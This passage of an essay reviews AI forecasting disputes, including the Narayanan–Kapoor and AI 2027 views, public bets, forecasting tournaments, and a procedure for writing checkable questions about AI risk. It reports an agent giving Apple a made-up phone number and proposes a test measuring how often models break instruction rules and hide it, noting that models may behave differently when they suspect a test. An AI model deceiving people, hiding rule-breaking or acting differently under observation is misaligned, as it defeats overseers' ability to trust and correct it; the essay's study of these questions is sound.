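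Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They had been reluctant to describe the world of 2035, but this gives readers one prediction about it, that it shouldn't include strong AGI. They don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone. They expect it to require long experience in the real world, and think their framework might survive if AI got there slowly. But the ten-year deadline still makes their view easier to test than before.

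The agreements on policy are more impressive. All the authors think that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that society needs other defenses in case alignment fails. They don't want today's AI to have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. They want independent auditors to examine advanced models, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow what companies are doing. They think putting AI to productive use is generally good. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company uses AI to improve AI very quickly without telling anyone.

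These proposals make sense to people who expect very different futures. An outside audit is useful whether AI is about to escape human control or is an ordinary product with ordinary defects. But the list leaves out the most divisive proposals, such as MIRI's proposed worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI. The authors also disagree about how much their shared precautions would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls outside the AI to keep working, while the *AI 2027* team expects them to fail against strong AGI unless somebody solves alignment.

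### The same 2027 and a different 2040

The two sides still disagree sharply about the long run. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Once AI can do all of AI research, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to speed up dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor think other things, such as a shortage of real-world data, could hold it back. Before then, both sides expect AI to improve at tests, make strange mistakes and spread gradually.

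So the next year or two may provide little evidence about who is right. Suppose one forecaster gives strong AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and another gives it a 1% chance. They may disagree completely about 2040. If strong AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the first forecaster will have given that result a 90% chance and the second 99%. Someone who initially trusted them equally should then favor the second by about 52% to 48%.

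So if a skeptic says in January 2028 that the fear of AI has been refuted because the world is still here, they will be claiming far too much. A concerned person makes the same mistake if they treat a record benchmark score as proof that catastrophe is coming, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expected record scores.

People at the workshop who disagreed about the long run couldn't find a near-term event to disagree about. Participants in the adversarial collaboration found plenty, such as whether a law would require tests, but learning the outcomes wouldn't change their minds about catastrophe. A good crux has to avoid both problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question that has the first problem. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model by 2030. Such a restriction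 would be big news, but it wouldn't favor either group's forecast.

At the end of the joint statement, its authors said they were working together on metrics to show in advance which kind of future was coming. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have published any as a group.

The nearest thing to the two sides working together is CRUX, a project that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced in 2026 in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. It gives AI agents long, messy tasks in the real world, because companies can train AI to do well on anything precise enough to be a benchmark. Its 17 researchers differ in what they expect from AI. They include Kapoor and Narayanan but nobody from the *AI 2027* team.

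In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded for about $1,000, most of it spent repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app. It also forgot where it had stored the right login details, so a person had to help, and it gave Apple a made-up phone number. Both sides of the joint statement could claim to have expected the agent to succeed while making mistakes like these.

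The second test is closer to the real dispute because it measures whether AI can do AI research. An AI attempted the same questions as two conference papers, and the researchers behind those papers scored its attempts 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World quotes one of them, David Africa, calling the AI's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that the slowest part of research limits the speed of the whole, so AI that is very good at some parts and very bad at others may not speed up progress much.

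The low scores fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations, but they don't count against *AI 2027*, which didn't predict that AI would pass this test by the summer of 2026. For the test to become a shared metric, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland would need to say what scores they expect in each of the next few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor would need to say what score would make them expect an intelligence explosion.

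## Whose predictions have come true so far?

Both sides have already made predictions that can be checked. The largest collection comes from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists tried to persuade each other. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

### Faster AI and dearer hydrogen

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those forecasts with events. Progress on four AI tests surprised nearly everyone. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred.

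| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave the Olympiad gold 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should now favor the experts by almost four to one on that result alone. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the tests weren't independent. The unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models explains most of all four results, so the fair ratio is much closer to four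 to one.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A forecaster who expected fast progress in every technology would therefore have been right about AI but wrong about hydrogen.

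Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they didn't beat the one that extends the trend.

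### Yudkowsky's 16%

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued about whether an AI could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out the terms, which involved no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credibility, because he had given it twice Christiano's probability. If none did, Christiano would get only an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

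In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that both systems scored 35 out of 42 and failed only on problem 6. Christiano's rules would usually count problem 6 as the hardest, and he had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

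Yudkowsky deserves only a little credit for winning, because he too had called the event unlikely, though Christiano had called it very unlikely. One reader at the time put the chance at 30%, and a prediction market put it at 58% until another reader bet it down to 40%.

The bet is a good model in one respect, because Christiano wrote down beforehand how losing would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. He also listed the limits of what the result would show, including that it wouldn't reveal much about the deep nature of intelligence.

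But both men fear an AI catastrophe, so the bet couldn't test that fear. It also barely tested their disagreement about whether AI would transform the economy gradually before it became dangerous. They considered betting on whether the world economy would double within four years before the world ended. Christiano noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end, when winning would be of little use to him. When the Olympiad bet paid out, one reader admitted to having lost track of the original disagreement.

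### A D and then an A

Skeptics have made bets too. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that new technologies overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. In early 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on his labor economics midterm, he made a bet with Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, with one attempt at each, and grade them as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A− or better on at least five. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row before this one, as Barnett notes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

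Within three months, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, an A equivalent to fourth place in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan suspected at first that the model had learned the answers from his blog. So he gave it a midterm from a new course with no earlier exams, and it got the top score. "This is the real deal," he wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. The bet is formally open until 2029, but traders on a prediction market have put Caplan's chance of winning at about 7%.

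Caplan's base rate was probably roughly right as a summary of new technologies. His mistake was relying on it after the technology had become easy to test, though to his credit he then ran the test twice.

People can be badly surprised by what AI can do and still reject the rest of the argument for AI catastrophe. Barnett, who had pressed MIRI for testable predictions, once expected slow progress himself. He and Tamay Besiroglu, another of Mechanize's founders, bet that AI would be slow to reach a list of milestones, which included Olympiad gold and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. On a page about that bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a comment apparently by one of them concedes that "my AI timelines were simply too long". Both men now run Mechanize, which aims to automate work, and neither has concluded that AI will kill everyone.

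### A fox wearing lipstick

In 2022, image generators such as DALL-E often confused who was holding what. A reader told Scott Alexander that this came from the lack of any internal model of the world, and that truly fixing it seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. They made a bet, which Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best available model could get every detail right in three of five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, with ten attempts at each. He announced victory after only a few months, which readers disputed. He had a better claim by the time he published *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* on Astral Codex Ten.

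The reader was wrong about how hard the problem was. But nobody thinks image generators are human-level AI, so Alexander's win showed less about intelligence than either of them might have expected in 2022. The reader also made a good point against Alexander, who by this account had predicted two years earlier that language models with 100 trillion parameters would appear by about 2022. None had appeared.

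### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a more ambitious test. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- follow a new film's plot and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
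- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, so he was claiming to be about that sure. A panel of judges will decide, and a task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They later made the mathematics task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to it. An AI now has to convert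 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and the papers must build only on mathematics already in the computer's libraries.

In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to a stored copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". But Marcus is a party to the bet, no judge has ruled, and he wrote this before the autumn's results in mathematics. In October, OpenAI posted hundreds of new mathematical papers, and the Xena Project reported that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check. The task of converting proofs into such code therefore looks close to solved, if it isn't solved already.

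Brundage will still find it hard to win. AI can fail at only two of the ten tasks, and judges may never agree that an AI's novel deserves a Pulitzer or its screenplay an Oscar. If they reject both, AI must succeed at all eight of the others. Marcus would win even if AI completed seven tasks, which would hardly show that AI is overrated. Recording how many tasks AI completed would therefore be more informative than recording who won.

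Marcus has a better record against the people who promise the most. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a version of that forecast as mostly false. Musk now says that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million both times and got no answer. The same collection includes a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million reward each, during 2025. That forecast was also false, by about nine months.

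### *AI 2027* at three-quarters speed

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known record among those worried about AI catastrophe. His essay "What 2026 looks like", published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, got the technology mostly right but the social effects mostly wrong. Many others misjudged those effects too. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that few people foresaw chatbots flattering users into delusion, and that the widely predicted flood of AI election manipulation didn't happen.

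*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it is full of numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, turned each numerical prediction into a speed, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario. In February 2026 they got about 0.65, so progress that takes a year in the story was taking a year and a half. Some results:

- AI was supposed to solve 85% of the problems on a popular coding test by mid-2025. The best system managed 74.5%.
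- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Assistants that could use a computer arrived on time and, as predicted, few people used them.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario's largest miss was public attention to AI, which a survey showed hadn't grown as predicted. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects and making computing power a top priority by mid-2026, but as far as the team can tell, this hasn't happened.

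These forecasters are grading their own predictions, and some of their choices affect the result. For the August estimate they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which probably improved their record, since their prediction for the coding test was far off. But an outsider's check on revenue favors them. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd isn't neutral either, as he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has long worried about AI.

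In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for the arrival of superintelligence and that their medians were later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades, 2027 is their most likely year even though they think superintelligence will probably arrive later. Some critics treat *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The title and month-by-month story make a stronger impression than the note, and the team could have prevented much of the confusion by putting the medians first.

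So far, events have followed the scenario well on compute, revenue and coding, though somewhat more slowly than predicted. The dates for its frightening predictions haven't arrived yet. At 75% of the original pace, AI would take over coding in mid-2027, meaning that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Hidden goals and biological weapons come later in the scenario.

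### New science, ahead of schedule

The joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025 was meant to make safe predictions. Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their co-authors expected that in early 2029 humans would still do most jobs and AIs would "not be able to independently discover new science". Less than a year after the statement, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

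Hardly anyone predicted this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd himself put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, did predict rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

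Whether the joint prediction has failed depends mostly on what "independently" means. People picked the problems and checked the results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so nobody was steering the proofs. Human mathematicians also spend much of their lives on questions that other people asked, and they still get credit for the answers, as with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Scientists also check each other's results all the time.

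The word "science" in the prediction covers more than mathematics. Mathematics is unusually good for training AI because it needs no laboratory and a proof is either right or wrong. Discovering a new drug or particle requires experiments that take months and produce results that are hard to interpret. Even in AI research, which needs only computers, the agent that Kapoor's team tested did badly on open questions. So the prediction has failed for mathematics, more than two years before its deadline, but it still holds for research in which somebody has to work out what to try and whether it worked.

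People on both sides were asked for a prediction cautious enough for all of them to accept, and the one they signed was too cautious. Neither side gains much from the error, because both made it. Narayanan and Kapoor can add that the other half of the sentence still looks right, since humans do most of the work. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

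In August 2025 the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) forecast when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. Navier–Stokes plainly counts, however much help the model had, so a question phrased this way would have avoided the argument over wording.

### The panel moves up

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts such questions to AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, and sometimes repeats one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the first repeat. Panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

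Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

The panel was forecasting a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the first time, so this was not a revision, despite the title. AGI here meant an AI on sale to the public that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost of the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The typical expert therefore puts the chance of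 AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. The experts' median date is much later than Kokotajlo expects and earlier than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The question is also partly about other people's opinions, since it asks when most panelists will agree. The institute had already corrected its first report on the panel for describing a question of this type as a direct forecast, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

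The expert panel's median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR, which measures this, reported on May 8 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours, three days before the last survey answers came in. Todd, a panel member, had forecast that AI would solve 32% of a very hard set of mathematics problems by the end of 2026, and by September it had solved 94%.

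Superforecasters haven't always been slower than others to expect AI progress. They expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033, according to a summary quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI matched the benchmark in 2026. Superforecasters may know more about forecasting than about mathematics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville says he doubted that language models could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge until they began solving important open problems. He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

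Well-known forecasters have changed their AGI timelines in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) finds that only Todd moved his date for AGI earlier in 2025, but that everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were probably reacting to the same few news stories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

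### What being right about capabilities is worth

People worried about AI catastrophe have predicted AI capabilities better than the skeptics have. Kokotajlo beat most experts, the experts in the tournament beat the superforecasters, who were less worried, and the firmest statements about what AI would never do came from skeptics. A reader weighing predictions about next year's models should lean toward the worried and discount what the people selling the models say. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever AI executives promise within six months arrives in six to 18.

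It is much less clear that this makes the concerned right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the danger from AI and other threats by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. However, the accuracy score mixes AI with hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and someone's judgment about hydrogen may be a poor guide to their judgment about AI. Too few AI questions have been resolved to do much better yet.

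The structure of the argument also limits how much evidence about capabilities can raise the probability of catastrophe. Someone who gives 60% to each of the four claims about capability, goals, takeover and extinction puts that probability at 13%. If the record of the last few years raises the first claim to 95%, the result rises to about 21%. Skeptics who relied on AI staying weak should make a similar change. But the median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and put catastrophe at 0.12%. If catastrophe requires powerful AI, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise that skeptic's estimate only to 0.13%.

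How quickly powerful AI arrives could matter more than whether it arrives. The same skeptics typically expected humans to remain the main force shaping the future until 2450, which would leave centuries to work out alignment and build defenses. A skeptic who was counting on that time, and who thought in 2024 that AI was thirty years from solving a great mathematical problem, has reason to rethink the other three claims too.

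None of the bets described here was about an AI's goals or whether people could stop an AI with bad ones. We can't infer a model's goals, if it has any, from whether it can solve Navier–Stokes. Stopping a dangerous AI depends on how companies, governments and the public react to early warnings. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument disagreed with him most about those reactions, and Kokotajlo, the best forecaster of the technology, got this kind of reaction wrong.

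## How can both sides make claims that near-term evidence can check?

Most of the predictions that anyone has been able to grade so far were about what AI can do. People who disagree about AI's goals, or about whether humans could stop it, need predictions about those things too. The arguments that failed, and the few that went better, suggest a procedure:

1. Name the claim in dispute: capability, goals, takeover or extinction.
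2. Restate the other side's view until they agree that you have it right.
3. Turn the claim into a question with a deadline and a resolution criterion, which is the rule that decides the answer.
4. Have each side write down a probability before anyone knows the answer.
5. Prefer questions on which the probabilities differ.
6. Say in advance how far each answer would move your estimate of the risk.
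7. If you decline to argue, say what would bring you back.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have more support than others. Naming the claim helped when superforecasters went through Carlsmith's premises, because it showed where they disagreed with him. Restating the other side's view has a more modest record. By the end of the adversarial collaboration, each side could list the other's best arguments, but hardly anyone had changed their mind. Restating a view probably won't win anyone over, but it does stop people from refuting positions nobody holds. Bryan Caplan has proposed a demanding version, the ideological Turing test, in which a person defends a view they reject so well that readers can't tell them from a believer. No experiment has tested the last step, but it takes almost no effort.

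The steps in the middle are easier to judge with an example.

### From a slogan to a question

Evidence can't settle whether "AI will soon do serious harm", because "soon" might mean next year or 2060, and "serious harm" might mean a wave of fraud or a million deaths. Experts also use broad terms. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" outcomes, a word that covered $100 billion of damage or the collapse of privacy as well as mass death.

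In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

The panel also estimated when such an event would come if it happens at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it will come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the typical expert's 62% gives about a 31% chance of the event by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

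Forecasts depend heavily on the threshold for damage. The threshold in Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* is 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and forecasters at one point gave that an 80% chance. They probably weren't five times as worried as the panel, because their dollar threshold was a hundredth of the panel's, and a bad software failure can cost $1 billion in a day.

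Somebody also has to decide when an event counts as caused by AI. A prediction-market question, *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, requires AI to be the "primary cause", with legal or moral fault as a suggested test. It also requires the harm to fall within three days, which rules out adding up a year of car crashes to reach the total. These rules work well for a self-driving bus that drives off a bridge, but less well for a hospital whose AI software fails after criminals attack it. People who expect cases like the hospital's should agree on a judge beforehand.

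The panel's question tests the slogan well but is a poor test of the case for AI catastrophe, because the harms the forecasters most often expected don't require an AI with goals of its own. They most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could give the event a 70% chance without changing their theory, so if it happened, a concerned person who cited it as a step toward takeover would be claiming too much.

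The question is also more useful for comparing some groups than others. If the event happens, someone who had trusted experts and the public equally should favor the experts by 62 to 35, or about 1.8 to one. Someone who had trusted superforecasters and experts equally should favor the superforecasters by only 1.1 to one.

### Separating speed from danger

Two people with different estimates of the risk may disagree about how dangerous powerful AI is, or only about how quickly it will arrive. A conditional forecast, which is a probability for one event given that another happens, can show which. The same survey asked about a far worse event, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists answered once on the assumption that AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and again on the assumption that by then it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical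 work. These are the median expert's answers:

| AI-caused catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose two people accept the figures for 2100 and treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. One gives rapid progress an 80% chance, which puts the total risk at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. The other gives it a 10% chance and gets 2.8%. Their totals differ threefold only because they disagree about how fast AI will progress, since they agree on the risk at each speed. They should make predictions about AI's progress, and by 2030 they will know whose were right.

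Now suppose two other people both give rapid progress a 50% chance, but one accepts the panel's figures and the other thinks they are all ten times too high. Their totals are 6% and 0.6%. Benchmark results won't narrow that gap, because the two already agree on how likely rapid progress is. They need questions about how AI behaves and how well people control it.

With the panel's figures, disagreement about speed can produce at most a fivefold gap by 2100, from 2% to 10%. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration ended about 170-fold apart, at 20% and 0.12%. They were forecasting a different event, but the gap is so large that most of it must come from disagreement about danger.

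The two scenarios leave out many possibilities, such as AI matching the best humans in 2036. Rapid progress might also come with other changes, like an arms race, so the table doesn't prove that speed by itself multiplies the risk by five. Optimistic and pessimistic panelists did agree on one reason speed might raise the risk, which is that it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

One of the panel's conditional forecasts can be checked much sooner. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and for 2031 the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion. Recorded losses could also rise because more victims report them, so it would take several years of totals close to either the slow or the rapid forecast to settle much.

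### One question about ability and one about behavior

Here is a question about capability that would divide the two sides better than most benchmarks do:

> By the end of 2028, will an AI system average at least 5 out of 6 for its work on the research questions behind ten papers from a leading AI conference? The system gets only the questions, plus six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers must have appeared after the system's training data ends. The papers' authors grade its work and that of a human team with the same budget, without knowing which is which. If nobody runs the test, the question is void.

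This extends the test on which Kapoor's team saw scores of 2 and 1. Hiding who did the work addresses the concern that researchers might grade a machine too harshly, and the human team shows whether 5 out of 6 is a reasonable score to require. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research within a few years should give a yes a high probability, such as 70%, and someone who thinks open-ended work will stay hard should give it a low one, such as 20%. With those forecasts, a yes would favor the first person by 3.5 to one, and a no would favor the second by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to one.

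Questions about misaligned behavior are harder to write. The obvious approach is to count incidents, but incidents also multiply because people use AI more. If use grows tenfold and the rate of bad behavior halves, there will be five times as many incidents even though the models have improved. A better question is about the rate:

> In early 2027 and again in early 2029, an outside organization gives the leading model from each of three companies the same 1,000 secret tasks. The model can complete each task only by breaking a rule in its instructions. Will the share of attempts in which the model breaks the rule and hides it fall by at least half at two or more of the companies?

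The tasks have to stay secret, since a company could otherwise train its model to pass them. The testers should report separately on attempts in which the model indicates that it suspects a test. That won't catch a model that suspects a test but doesn't indicate it, so a concerned person may decide that even a large fall in the rate would be weak evidence. Anyone who decides this should say so in 2027, before they know whether the rate fell.

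### Writing the numbers down first

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that everybody makes forecasts about AI, including people who only call a risk "negligible", and that stating forecasts in words hides how much people disagree. In an old exercise that Hickman cites, 23 NATO officers assigned very different odds to the same everyday phrases.

Probability estimates can mislead too. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say this is about a thousand times the probability they would call techno-optimism. An estimate is more useful when it is tied to a decision, such as which laws a person would support at 15% and oppose at 1%.

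A written probability also lets people see later who was right. Hickman's example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On February 9, 2022, Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December and 45% in late January, and they raised it to 70% on February 11. The invasion began on February 24. Hickman works for Metaculus and chose a case that makes it look good, but readers can check Metaculus's failed forecasts on the same site, and newspaper columns are harder to check this way.

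Hickman also gives an example of two people saying in advance what would change their minds. A skeptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, and a concerned person puts it at 10%. Both agree they would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The concerned person gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs to 10.2%.

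The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent, because today's estimate must equal the average of the possible future estimates, weighted by their probability. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to that average, which is ten times the skeptic's current estimate. Someone who starts at one in a million and gives the attack a 1% chance can't consistently go higher than one in 10,000 afterward. Hickman calls the change tenfold, which would mean one in 100,000 and would be consistent. The concerned person's numbers are consistent, but they imply that the estimate should fall to 9.2% if the attack never comes.

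Skeptics often sound open-minded by promising to become very worried about AI catastrophe if something fairly likely happens. If they mean it, they should already be more worried, because their current estimate of the risk should account for the chance of that event. It takes about a minute to check whether it does.

The example also shows why a question needs to pass both of the last two tests in the procedure. The attack would favor the concerned person's forecast by 80 to one, but it would raise that person's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe by only a fifth of a percentage point. The adversarial collaboration's measure of a crux's value is meant to screen out such questions.

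### How good questions go bad

Even professionals make mistakes with wording. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in the first report on its panel that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers noticed that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

The answers to those two questions can differ widely. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it did and 15% to say so if it didn't. The expert should then predict a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%. Anyone who reports this as a 30% chance of rapid progress overstates the expert's estimate by half. Some panelists probably misread the question too, so nobody can now recover what they meant.

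The institute corrected the report. The institute had a sensible reason for the odd wording, since people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. The simplest remedy is to ask experts for both their own probability and the predicted vote.

A question can also miss an event that most people would think it covered. When the panel forecast whether a major government would restrict an AI model by 2030, only limits on a model's initial release counted. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled, correctly under the question's wording, that this didn't count because the models were already out. But that ruling doesn't support a skeptic who had said that governments would never step in. People who write such questions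 should list a few near misses and say how they would rule on each.

Benchmark results can also be hard to interpret. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, and none of those had solved more than one. The experts did underestimate AI, but two extra problems are weak evidence of how much.

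Repeated attempts also make a test less reliable. When superforecasters predicted that AI would soon beat their score on ForecastBench, several added that this wouldn't mean much. According to Good Judgment, one warned that with enough evaluations, some model would eventually beat that score by chance. Question writers should therefore specify how many attempts count, or require a second success on fresh problems.

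Finally, several questions may measure the same thing. In the 2022 tournament, faster progress in language models explained most of the results on the four AI tests. Two people who want a fair contest should choose questions whose answers don't all depend on the same development, such as one about research ability, one about hidden rule-breaking and one about how governments respond to an accident.

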